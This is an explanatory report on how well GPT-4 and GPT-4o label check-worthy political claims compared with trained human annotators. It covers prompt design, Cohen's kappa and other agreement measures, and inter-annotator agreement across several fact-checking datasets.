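# GPT-4 and GPT-4o as annotators of check-worthy claims: agreement with trained people and the effect of the prompt

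## Check-worthy claims, and how people and models label them

Fact-checkers find out whether public statements are true and publish the answers. Politicians and other public figures make far more statements than fact-checkers can examine, so someone must first pick out the check-worthy claims, which are factual claims that matter enough to the public to be worth checking. People used to do this by reading transcripts sentence by sentence. More recently, researchers have given the task to large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT. This report examines how reliably two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, pick out the claims that trained people would pick.

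GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not label check-worthy claims very reliably in the most direct test. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) compared both models with three linguists on Hebrew sentences from the Israeli parliament. The linguists agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the linguists reached only 0.25 to 0.28, even with the best prompts the researchers found.

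### Why fact-checkers select before they check

Fact-checking is slow, and few people do it. In *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, Hassan, Arslan and colleagues estimated that researching and writing a typical article about one claim takes about a day, while a phrase in the news reaches blogs in about two and a half hours. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) counted about 160 fact-checking organisations worldwide. They divide the work into four stages: monitoring the media, detecting claims, checking them and publishing the result. They note that most automation research started from a ready-made list of claims and so skipped the first two stages.

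Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, had people label what the candidates said in 33 US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Of the 22,281 sentences with a settled label, 5,318 were check-worthy, or about 160 a debate. If each claim took a day to check, one fact-checker would need about 160 days for a single debate. Even with good labels, then, there are too many claims to check quickly, so ClaimBuster, the system that Hassan and colleagues built from these debates, scores every sentence so that fact-checkers can check the highest-scoring ones first.

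### Two judgements in one label

A claim is check-worthy if it is both verifiable and important. It is verifiable if evidence could show it to be true or false, even if it is trivial, and important if the public has a reason to care whether it is true. "Next Tuesday is Election Day" is verifiable but unimportant, so it is not check-worthy.

Verifiability is easier to judge than importance, but some cases are still hard. "I woke up at 7am today" is either true or false, but outsiders have no evidence to settle it. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, who worked with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, excluded such claims about personal experience. Importance changes with the news. Claims about the European Union, for example, mattered much more to the British public after the 2016 referendum than before it. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues therefore dropped importance from their labels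 and left it to fact-checkers as an editorial decision. This made the labels less subjective but produced a longer list of claims. By their definition, about 42 per cent of the sentences in a set of British political TV programmes were claims, whereas 24 per cent of those in the American debates were check-worthy. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in more than the definition.

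Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, also distinguish factuality from check-worthiness. They treat factuality as nearly self-explanatory and check-worthiness as dependent on context and time, which is why the criterion for check-worthiness tends to differ between datasets. One dataset uses interest to the general public, while another uses potential harm or relevance to policymakers.

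The Hebrew study combines both judgements in a three-label scheme that goes back to ClaimBuster. *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (Hassan, Li and Tremayne, 2015) introduced the scheme, and *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) still uses it, for claims from an extremist web forum.

| ClaimBuster label | What belongs there | Example from the US debates | Nearest label in the Hebrew study |
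|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | Opinions, beliefs, declarations, many questions | "But I think it's time to talk about the future." | Not a factual proposition |
| Unimportant factual | Factual claims the public would not care to see checked | "Next Tuesday is Election Day." | Not worth checking |
| Check-worthy factual | Factual claims whose truth would interest the public | "He voted against the first Gulf War." | Worth checking |

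The last column uses the word "nearest" because the two schemes treat opinions differently. ClaimBuster labels opinions non-factual. Goldin and colleagues, in the definitions they wrote for the models, label them "not worth checking", with the example "Chocolate ice cream is the best dessert", and keep "not a factual proposition" for questions, commands and exclamations. Their definition of "worth checking" mentions only verifiability. Importance appears only in the definition of "not worth checking", which covers obvious truths, opinions, and claims that nobody can verify or that are not important to check. An unimportant but checkable sentence therefore fits both definitions, and a model given only these definitions has to guess which label the linguists would have chosen.

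### Guidelines, training and the majority vote

An annotator is a person or model that assigns labels to sentences by a fixed scheme. Human annotators work from annotation guidelines, which define each label, give examples and set rules for doubtful cases. Guidelines alone rarely make people consistent, so researchers also train them. Everyone who labelled for ClaimBuster began with 40 practice sentences, and after each answer the website showed the correct label with an explanation from three experts. Hassan and colleagues also ran workshops and mixed in test sentences, about one in ten, whose labels the experts had already agreed. Of 405 participants, 101 did well enough on these to be rated top quality. The researchers had tried a crowdsourcing platform in a pilot but were dissatisfied with the labels. They thought the task needed some knowledge of US politics and training that they could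 not give over such a platform.

Even trained people disagree about labels, but scoring a model requires one reference label per sentence, usually chosen by majority vote. For ClaimBuster, Arslan and colleagues collected labels for each sentence until one label had at least two votes from top-quality participants and more than half of all top-quality votes. Most sentences needed two or three votes, though a few needed more than a dozen. The Hebrew team used the majority label from its three linguists, all native speakers.

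Accuracy is the share of sentences on which a model's label equals the reference label. Because the reference label is the linguists' majority vote, a sentence on which they split two to one counts the same as one on which all three agreed, and a model's label is counted as wrong if it matches the outvoted linguist's.

### Four kinds of prompt

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher sends a model to instruct it. Prompts for labelling differ mainly in how much of the guidelines they contain. Goldin and colleagues illustrate the label "worth checking" with the sentence "There are 700,000 pensioners in the State of Israel."

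A **zero-shot prompt** gives the model the names of the labels, the sentence about pensioners, and an instruction to answer with one label and nothing else. The prompt in the Hebrew study gave no definitions either, so the model had to rely on the ordinary meaning of "worth checking" in its training text.

An **instruction prompt** adds a definition of each label, sometimes with simple made-up examples. Goldin and colleagues gave "The Earth is flat" as an example of a claim worth checking and "The sun rises in the east" as one that is not. The model then has to apply those definitions to a remark about pensioners, which is unlike either example.

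A **few-shot prompt** also contains sentences that people have already labelled. Here the model saw the definitions and then twelve parliamentary sentences, four for each label and none from the test, before the sentence about pensioners. These examples show how the linguists separated the labels in ordinary parliamentary talk, which the definitions leave open.

A **chain-of-thought prompt** tells the model to reason in steps before it gives a label. For the sentence about pensioners, the model might first work out whether it states a fact, whether public statistics could settle it and whether the number matters to anyone. The Hebrew prompts allowed only the label as output, so the model could not write out its reasoning.

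Researchers do not use these names consistently. Some call any prompt without labelled examples "zero-shot", even one that contains pages of definitions, so two "zero-shot" results may come from quite different instructions. Majer and Šnajder avoid the problem by sorting prompts into four levels, from a bare yes-or-no question up to the full guidelines with their examples.

A language model writes a piece of a word at a time, and at each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable, so the same prompt should produce the same label each time, which is why Goldin and colleagues chose zero. In practice, repeated runs can still differ a little. When OpenAI introduced a separate "seed" setting in 2023 to make outputs reproducible, it promised consistent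 results only "most of the time". Even a label that stays the same across runs can be wrong.

### The hope that models could replace annotators

Labelling by hand takes time and money. Collecting the ClaimBuster labels took 26 months, and the best participants earned up to ten cents a sentence. Majer and Šnajder add that a labelled dataset covers one language, one kind of text and one definition of what is worth checking, so people must label again when the definition changes. With a model, a researcher can rewrite the definition and rerun the prompt the same afternoon. Fact-checking organisations have also spent years refining their principles for choosing claims, and a prompt looked like a direct way to give those principles to a model.

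In an early study, *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. They scored both against the labels of political science students they had trained, counting only the texts on which two students agreed. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, and it cost roughly a thirtieth as much.

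The finding was important at the time, but it has little bearing on check-worthiness because none of the tasks involved judging whether a claim deserved checking. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4. The prompts were "zero-shot" only in a loose sense because they included the researchers' codebook, which makes them more like the Hebrew study's instruction prompts than its zero-shot ones. The study measured accuracy against the trained students' labels, so the model could score higher than the crowd workers but not higher than the students.

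Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with itself more often than two trained students agreed with each other. Two runs of the model gave the same label to 91 per cent of texts at the default temperature and 97 per cent at a temperature of 0.2, while the students matched on 79 per cent. Two runs of one model are a bit like one person answering twice, so their high agreement shows that the model is consistent, but not whether it applies the label as the students do.

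Researchers have since grown more cautious. Ocampo and colleagues list the known problems: performance depends on how subjective the task is, some models are biased towards whichever label the prompt lists first, and the choice of model and prompt can change the results substantially. They still use models to save labour, but a person also labels every claim, and a second person decides when the first person and the model disagree or when the model's repeated answers all differ.

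### GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

GPT-4 is a large language model that accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI announced it on 14 March 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version that could take in the equivalent of more than 300 pages at once, followed on 6 November 2023 (Crouse, 2023), and GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and did significantly better in other languages, which is relevant to a test on Hebrew.

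OpenAI has since replaced all three with stronger models and is ending the remaining access to them. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT first. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) set the removal for 13 February 2026 and let business and education customers keep the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

Researchers mostly use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, where the older versions lasted longer. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o to shut down there on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and by November its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them. Two later versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, remain available until 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as their replacement. Researchers can repeat the Hebrew test on GPT-4o itself only until then, unless OpenAI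 agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it says is possible in some cases.

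## Accuracy, Cohen's kappa and agreement by chance

Goldin and colleagues reported accuracy and Cohen's kappa for each prompt, and the two did not always rise and fall together. With labelled examples added to its prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 58.9 per cent, but its kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.25. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference labels, while kappa measures how far that agreement exceeds what two annotators would reach by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label.

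### How kappa corrects for chance

Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, shows why raw agreement can mislead. One observer answers "yes" to 20 questions out of 100 and "no" to the other 80. A second observer ignores the questions and always answers "no", yet agrees with the first on 80 of them. A third observer also answers "yes" 20 times, but chooses those questions independently of the first observer, and the two still agree on 68.

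Kappa takes this kind of agreement out:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of sentences to which both annotators give the same label. If one of the annotators is the reference label, p_o is simply accuracy. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum over all labels of the share of sentences to which the first annotator gives the label multiplied by the share to which the second does. For the observers who each say "yes" 20 per cent of the time, p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. That equals their observed agreement, so their kappa is 0. The observer who always says "no" also gets 0, because p_o and p_e are then both 0.80.

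The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa also equals 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e), which is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. Kappa is negative when two annotators disagree more often than chance would predict.

Chance agreement is calculated, since nobody observes which labels were guesses. In AgreeStat's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that the products in p_e are probabilities of agreement only if the annotators label independently of each other, and competent annotators do not. It is safer to read p_e as a baseline, the agreement two annotators would reach if they kept their label frequencies but ignored the sentences.

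### An example in which accuracy rises and kappa falls

In this invented example, people labelled 100 sentences, 50 as worth checking, 20 as not worth checking and 30 as not factual. Two models labelled the same sentences, and the table compares their labels with the people's.

| People's label | A: worth checking | A: not worth checking | A: not factual | B: worth checking | B: not worth checking | B: not factual | Total |
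|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth checking | 20 | 20 | 10 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Not worth checking | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Not factual | 3 | 7 | 20 | 19 | 2 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 43 | 32 | 83 | 6 | 11 | 100 |

Model A matches the people on 20 + 16 + 20 = 56 sentences, so its accuracy is 0.56. Its chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.43 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.307, and its kappa is (0.56 − 0.307)/(1 − 0.307) = 0.37.

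Model B matches the people on 60 sentences, so it is more accurate. But its chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.11 = 0.46, so its kappa is only (0.60 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.26.

Model B labels 83 of the 100 sentences as worth checking, including 48 of the 50 that are. It correctly labels only 3 of the 20 sentences that are not worth checking and 9 of the 30 that are not factual. Its accuracy is 0.60, only ten points higher than the 0.50 that a program would reach by labelling every sentence as worth checking.

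A model that leans towards one label can therefore gain accuracy and lose kappa, even when both are calculated against the same labels. This is one possible reason for GPT-4o's results in Hebrew. Another is that accuracy compares it with the linguists' majority label, while the reported kappa is the average of the model's kappas with each of the three linguists.

### How one common label pulls kappa down

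The correction can also make good agreement look poor. Bland shows this for two observers who each judge a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability, whatever the true answer. If that probability is 90 per cent, the observers agree on 82 per cent of cases, however common "yes" is. Bland's formula gives a kappa of 0.64 if half the true answers are "yes", 0.39 if 90 per cent are, and 0.25 if 95 per cent are. The observers are equally accurate in all three cases, but kappa falls because chance agreement rises towards 82 per cent as "yes" becomes more common. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

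This problem arose with GPT-4o in *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*. Ribeiro and Zutshi (2026) wrote a rule-based program to find comments in which viewers of low-carbohydrate diet channels report that their health has improved, and a person checked a sample of its choices. GPT-4o then labelled the same sample, using detailed guidelines and 28 examples that the person had already labelled. It agreed with the person on 394 of 471 comments (83.7 per cent), but kappa was 0.297.

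The sample was lopsided because it came only from comments that the program had already picked out, and the person judged about 90 per cent of them to be real reports of improvement. Solving the kappa formula with the reported agreement and kappa gives a chance agreement of about 77 per cent. GPT-4o and the person therefore agreed 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 23.

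Ribeiro and Zutshi reported two indices to explain the low kappa. The bias index measures how far two annotators differ in how often they use a label. It was only 0.076, so they concluded that the common label had lowered kappa, rather than a systematic difference between the annotators. The prevalence index measures how lopsided the agreements are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* defines it as the number of joint "yes" labels minus the number of joint "no" labels, divided by the number of items. Ribeiro and Zutshi report 0.892, but by that definition the index cannot be larger than the raw agreement of 0.837, so they must have used another formula. Their other figures imply a value of about 0.73, which still means the agreements are very lopsided.

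The common label is only part of the explanation, however. Ribeiro and Zutshi also compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the same comments. The two models agreed on 94.3 per cent, with a kappa of 0.771. Chance agreement between them works out at about 0.75, almost the same as between GPT-4o and the person. Kappa was much higher because the models disagreed on 27 comments, compared with 77 for GPT-4o and the person.

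The published figures are consistent with the person rejecting about 45 comments, GPT-4o rejecting about 80, and both rejecting about 24 of the same ones. So they agreed well on which comments to accept but poorly on which to reject. Raw agreement doesn't show this, but it partly explains the low kappa.

Kappa can be high even when the labels are very uneven, if the annotators also agree on the rare cases. In *Building an annotated corpus for automatic metadata extraction* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people judged whether a computer had split up bibliographic references correctly. One pair judged 36,198 references, and each person marked about 95 per cent "correct". Agreement expected by chance was 90.5 per cent, but they agreed on 98.5 per cent, which gave a kappa of 0.842.

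### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from a small test is only an estimate. Bland gives an approximate standard error, which shows how much the figure would vary from one sample of sentences to another:

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

where n is the number of sentences. About 95 per cent of the time, the range from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it will contain the true value. For Model A in the invented example the standard error is 0.07, so its range runs from 0.22 to 0.51. For Model B it is 0.09, and the range runs from 0.08 to 0.44. The gap of 0.11 between the two models is not much bigger than the standard error of either, so 100 sentences are too few to be confident about which has the higher kappa. With 56 sentences, the size of the Hebrew test, Model A's standard error would be about 0.10.

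Model B has the larger standard error mainly because its chance agreement is higher, which makes the denominator smaller. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa typically has a large standard error when some labels are much more common than others. In the YouTube study, for example, the person and GPT-4o also judged whether each comment was about the commenter's own experience, and nearly all were. They disagreed on 9 of 472 comments, and kappa was 0.658. The person and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 3 of 471, and kappa was 0.839, so a difference of six comments changed kappa by 0.18.

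The simple formula is slightly cautious because it tends to overestimate the standard error. Jacob Cohen published it with kappa in 1960, and Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) corrected it in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*. In their example, with 200 cases, three labels and a kappa of 0.429, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.062 and the corrected formula gives 0.054. The difference is too small to change the conclusions about the invented models.

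### What counts as a good kappa

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Negative values are "poor" agreement, 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On this scale, agreement among the three Hebrew linguists was moderate (0.58), and agreement between the model and the linguists was fair with the best prompts.

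Landis and Koch named ranges of kappa as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same patient records. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Bland prefers Douglas Altman's later version, which calls 0 to 0.20 "poor" and the top band "very good", because Landis and Koch's "almost perfect" seems to him too good to be true.

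The band a kappa value falls in depends on how common each answer is and on sampling error, as well as on the quality of the labelling. Agreement between Bland's two observers, each right 90 per cent of the time, falls from "substantial" to "fair" when "yes" answers become more common. Sampling error leaves Model B with a range of 0.08 to 0.44, which includes values in three bands.

Most importantly, the bands don't account for how the labels will be used. Models A and B are both in the "fair" band, but Model A would give a fact-checker 25 sentences, 20 of them worth checking, and miss 30 of the 50 check-worthy ones. Model B would give them 83 sentences and miss only 2. An organisation with enough staff to sort through a long list might choose B despite its lower kappa. AgreeStat similarly points out that standards of quality differ from one field to another.

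A statistically significant kappa shows only that the labels were not random, so it does not establish good agreement either. In a study that Bland describes, ten therapists classified 40 statements from family discussions. Their kappa of 0.43 was far too high to be due to chance, yet on some statements they split between all three available labels.

### Other measures of agreement

Most alternatives to Cohen's kappa use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies.

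Fleiss' kappa works for many annotators. It pools all their labels regardless of who gave them, so if 40 per cent of all labels are "worth checking", the chance that two labels are both "worth checking" is 0.4 × 0.4.

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels. It can handle sentences that some annotators skipped, as long as at least two labelled each one. It adds a small correction for small test sets, which makes little difference beyond a few dozen sentences.

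Gwet designed the coefficient AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox. It also starts from pooled frequencies, but it estimates chance agreement by multiplying each label's frequency by one minus that frequency, adding up the results and dividing by the number of labels minus one. This estimate falls as one label becomes dominant, whereas in the kappas it rises. In the YouTube comparison, where kappa was 0.297, AC1 would be about 0.79.

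The Brennan–Prediger coefficient is simpler still. It sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, whatever the annotators did.

On an evenly balanced table, the choice hardly matters. Gwet's chapter works through one with two labels and 75 per cent agreement, and all of these coefficients come out at about 0.50. On the invented example, they disagree about which model is better:

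| Measure | Model A | Model B | "Worth checking" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| F1 for "worth checking" | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The last column shows the results for the program that reads nothing. Its AC1 is 0.37, higher than Model A's. This is a serious drawback of AC1 for testing whether a model can tell the labels apart. AC1 suits cases where nearly all the items really do belong to one label and the annotators know it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* compared kappa and AC1 over a range of such cases. Kappa began to show the paradox once the common label passed about 60 per cent, while AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement throughout.

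All of these measures count every disagreement equally. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, lets researchers decide in advance that some disagreements are worse than others, for instance that dismissing a check-worthy claim is worse than confusing a trivial fact with a question.

F1 makes no correction for chance and describes only one label, in this case "worth checking". It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "worth checking" labels that are right) and recall (the share of the check-worthy sentences that the model finds). Many studies of check-worthiness report F1 but not kappa, and a reader cannot calculate one from the other without the label counts, because F1 leaves out the sentences that neither the model nor the people marked as worth checking and kappa includes them.

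In another invented case, a model and a person both mark the same 30 sentences, and each marks 10 more that the other does not. F1 is 0.75 however many sentences neither marks, but kappa is 0.25 if there are 10 such sentences, 0.58 if there are 50 and 0.74 if there are 950. A reader who knows F1, the total number of sentences and how many the model and the person each marked can rebuild the two-label table and calculate kappa. These figures are not enough with three labels, as in the Hebrew scheme, because the F1 score for "worth checking" does not measure how well the model separates the other two.

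## How far trained people agree on what is worth checking

The three Hebrew linguists agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.58, which is typical for this kind of work. Annotators on similar tasks in other languages mostly reach between 0.4 and 0.75. The figure depends on what annotators have to decide and on how and when researchers measure agreement.

### Five English datasets

Majer and Šnajder tested models on five English datasets and collected the agreement figures that the original researchers had published.

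| Dataset | Who labelled | What they decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster (US presidential debates) | 101 trained participants, mostly students | Non-factual, unimportant factual or check-worthy | None reported |
| CheckThat! 2022 (COVID-19 tweets) | Two to five people per tweet | Is there a verifiable claim? Should a professional check it? | Fleiss' kappa 0.75 and 0.70 |
| Environmental claims (company reports) | 16 domain experts | Does the text present a product or service as good for the environment? | Krippendorff's alpha 0.47 |
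| NewsClaims (COVID-19 news) | Three crowd workers per sentence | Does the sentence make a claim on one of four topics? | 0.405 |
| PoliClaim (US governors' speeches) | Two PhD students | Does the sentence state a verifiable fact? | Cohen's kappa 0.69 |

ClaimBuster has no agreement figure, but Arslan and colleagues published how many votes it took to settle each sentence's label. Two votes were enough only if they were matching votes from top-quality participants. Two votes settled 64 per cent of the non-factual sentences and 52 per cent of the check-worthy ones, but only 35 per cent of the unimportant factual ones. At the other extreme, a remark about Ross Perot taking "the first shot at the press" needed 15 votes before it was labelled non-factual.

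Majer and Šnajder tested their models on a part of ClaimBuster that is probably easier, the 1,032 sentences whose labels three experts agreed on. The top-quality participants mislabelled only 5 per cent of these when they appeared as hidden test sentences. That figure understates their error rate, because participants were rated top-quality for doing well on the same sentences.

CheckThat! is a yearly competition in which research teams build systems for fact-checking tasks. Nakov, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Identifying Relevant Claims*, describe the questions annotators answered to label tweets. Annotators first decided whether a tweet contained a verifiable claim, for example about a quantity, a law or a cause. They then decided whether a professional fact-checker should verify it, considering whether it was likely to be false,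 of public interest or harmful. Claims that a layperson could easily check did not qualify.

Two of the datasets select claims by topic, while the others select them by importance. According to *Multilingual and Multi-topical Benchmark of Fine-tuned Language models and Large Language Models* (2023), experts labelled 2,647 passages from company reports and earnings calls for the environmental claims dataset. They used a European Commission definition that covers any suggestion in marketing that a product or service is good for the environment or does less damage than its competitors.

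To build the NewsClaims dataset, Gangi Reddy, Chinthakindi and colleagues (2021) showed Mechanical Turk workers a whole article with one sentence highlighted. Three workers judged whether the sentence made a claim about the origin, transmission or cure of COVID-19, or about protection from it. Only sentences that all three accepted were labelled as claims, so if two workers accepted a sentence and one did not, a model that agrees with the two is marked wrong. Majer and Šnajder noticed that some of the reference labels in this dataset looked mistaken.

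In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) deliberately left importance out of PoliClaim's definition of a claim, so that the definition would depend only on a sentence's content and, at most, a little of its context. Two annotators who knew the research on claim detection well labelled 816 sentences independently, with an agreement of 0.69, and then met to settle their disagreements. Most of these were about sentences whose verifiability was unclear.

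### WorthIt: two judgements by the same two people

In *WorthIt*, Daffara, Ramponi and Tonelli (2025) collected 2,160 Italian tweets from 2017 to 2022 about migration, climate change and public health, choosing those with the most likes and retweets in each month. Two native speakers with a background in linguistics and language technology labelled all of them. They first decided whether each tweet was verifiable. If it was, they rated whether a professional fact-checker should verify it, on a five-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes".

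The questions came from CheckThat!, and the annotators added rules for awkward cases after a pilot. For example, reported speech always counts as verifiable, but sentences with vague quantities such as "many promises" do not. Posts about marches and meetings are verifiable but generally not check-worthy.

The annotators then worked in four rounds, with a discussion in each. They corrected mistakes caused by inattention but kept their own labels when they had interpreted a post differently. After the discussions, alpha was 0.83 for verifiability and 0.69 for check-worthiness.

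In the label counts that Daffara and colleagues published, one annotator rated 1,011 posts "probably yes" or "definitely yes" and the other rated 784 that way. They agreed on 739 of these posts, so only 45 of the stricter annotator's posts are missing from the other's list. The two seem to differ more in their thresholds than in their ideas of what matters.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of agreement on importance alone. The two annotators agreed that 1,341 posts were verifiable, and on those posts Cohen's kappa for check-worthiness must lie between about 0.48 and 0.69. The range is wide because the counts don't show how each annotator rated the posts that only that annotator found verifiable.

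Daffara and colleagues also tested ten models, counting a post as check-worthy only if both annotators had labelled it that way. Six were fine-tuned classifiers, smaller language models that the researchers trained further on the labelled posts. The other four were chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, and each received five labelled examples in its prompt.

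The two annotators' lists of check-worthy posts matched each other with an F1 score of 0.82. The best classifier reached 0.75 and the best chat model 0.68. The classifiers did slightly better when they were also trained to predict verifiability. On average, 90 to 95 per cent of a classifier's 25 highest-ranked posts were check-worthy.

The chat models had more trouble linking the two judgements. Daffara and colleagues first asked them about verifiability, then included the answer in the question about check-worthiness. This helped the two Italian models but not the two multilingual ones. In this set-up the four models labelled between 13 and 30 per cent of posts unverifiable but check-worthy, which the guidelines rule out. They also rarely labelled posts verifiable but not check-worthy, a combination that covers 28 per cent of posts in the human labels. When prompted in English, Llama 3.1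 found 99 per cent of the check-worthy posts, but only because it marked about nine in ten posts as check-worthy. None of the four models did best with the annotation guidelines in its prompt.

### Importance divides people more than verifiability, with exceptions

In other datasets where the same people made both judgements, as in WorthIt, they agreed less once they also had to judge whether a claim was worth checking. *MM-Claims* (2022) covers social media posts that combine text and images. Alpha was 0.53 on the training posts and 0.57 on the test posts when annotators only had to say whether a post contained a verifiable claim. It fell to 0.39 and 0.47 when the claims were split into check-worthy and not check-worthy. The extra label alone does not explain the fall. People agree less often by chance when they have more labels, so alpha would have risen if the annotators had made the split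 without any disagreement.

In CheckThat! the gap is smaller, 0.75 against 0.70. In ClaimBuster the most common mistake on the hidden test sentences was marking an unimportant factual sentence as check-worthy, and those two labels differ only in importance.

Ni and colleagues use the sentence "human-induced climate change is an immediate and severe threat" to explain why importance is harder to judge. A climate scientist might find it self-evident and not worth checking, while someone who distrusts climate models would want it checked. An annotator needs to know who disputes the claim and why, which the sentence doesn't state.

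Professional fact-checkers also differ in what they choose to check. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) compared the choices of nine fact-checking outlets in four US debates from 2016. Only one of the 5,415 sentences was chosen by all nine. *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat!* (2021) also reports low agreement between media sources, which it attributes to bias in what each outlet selects. However, outlets have limited time and may skip claims they consider worth checking, so the overlap between them is a harsher test of agreement than asking annotators to label every sentence.

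Konstantinovskiy and colleagues removed importance from their scheme, but their annotators still reached an alpha of only 0.46 across seven categories. Most of the disagreement was between "other type of claim" and "not a claim". The first is for claims that don't fit a specific category such as quantities or laws, so the guidelines gave annotators little help in applying it.

Verifiability can be hard to judge even with a good definition. Ni and colleagues point out that "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" may express a feeling or a claim that someone could check against university rankings.

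Agreement also differs a great deal between two datasets of environmental claims, although annotators did not judge importance in either. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.82 for green claims in tweets and 0.47 for the dataset from company reports. In *ClaimPT* (2026), which covers Portuguese news articles, annotators only had to find claims, and the F1 score between them was 0.50. The kind of text and the clarity of the rule can evidently matter as much as whether annotators have to judge importance.

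Agreement was unusually high on two questions in the pilot for the CheckThat! tweets. In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) found a Fleiss' kappa above 0.9 for verifiability and 0.8 for whether a fact-checker should verify the claim. Kappa was only 0.4 to 0.5 for the questions about falsehood, public interest and harm, which were meant to inform the decision on whether a fact-checker should verify the claim.

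Alam and colleagues do not explain this. The pilot was small, with 305 English and 140 Arabic tweets for these questions. Its annotators met after each batch, revised the guidelines and went back over earlier labels. On the larger dataset, agreement on check-worthiness was 0.70, closer to the other studies.

### Why the figures are not strictly comparable

These datasets can't be reliably ranked by their agreement figures, partly because the researchers used different measures. The measures include Fleiss' kappa, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Gangi Reddy and colleagues report "Krippendorff's kappa", by which they probably mean alpha. *ClaimPT* reports an F1 score, which is not corrected for chance. The number of labels also varies, from two in PoliClaim to seven in Konstantinovskiy and colleagues' scheme.

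How common each label is can change an agreement score more than the choice of coefficient does. Ni and colleagues' two annotators also relabelled 140 COVID-19 tweets by the PoliClaim rule, and their kappa was only 0.58, compared with 0.69 on the speeches. But 81 per cent of the tweets contained a factual claim, compared with 64 per cent of the speech sentences, so chance agreement was higher on the tweets. If each annotator used the labels about as often as they appear in the final data, the two agreed on roughly 87 per cent of the tweets and 86 per cent of the speech sentences, so the lower kappa does not mean that they found the tweets harder.

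The PoliClaim figure comes from before the annotators discussed anything, whereas Daffara and colleagues calculated WorthIt's 0.83 and 0.69 after four rounds of discussion and correction. Without the corrections, both WorthIt figures would have been lower, by an unknown amount. The gap between 0.83 and 0.69 is more informative than either number, since both judgements went through the same process.

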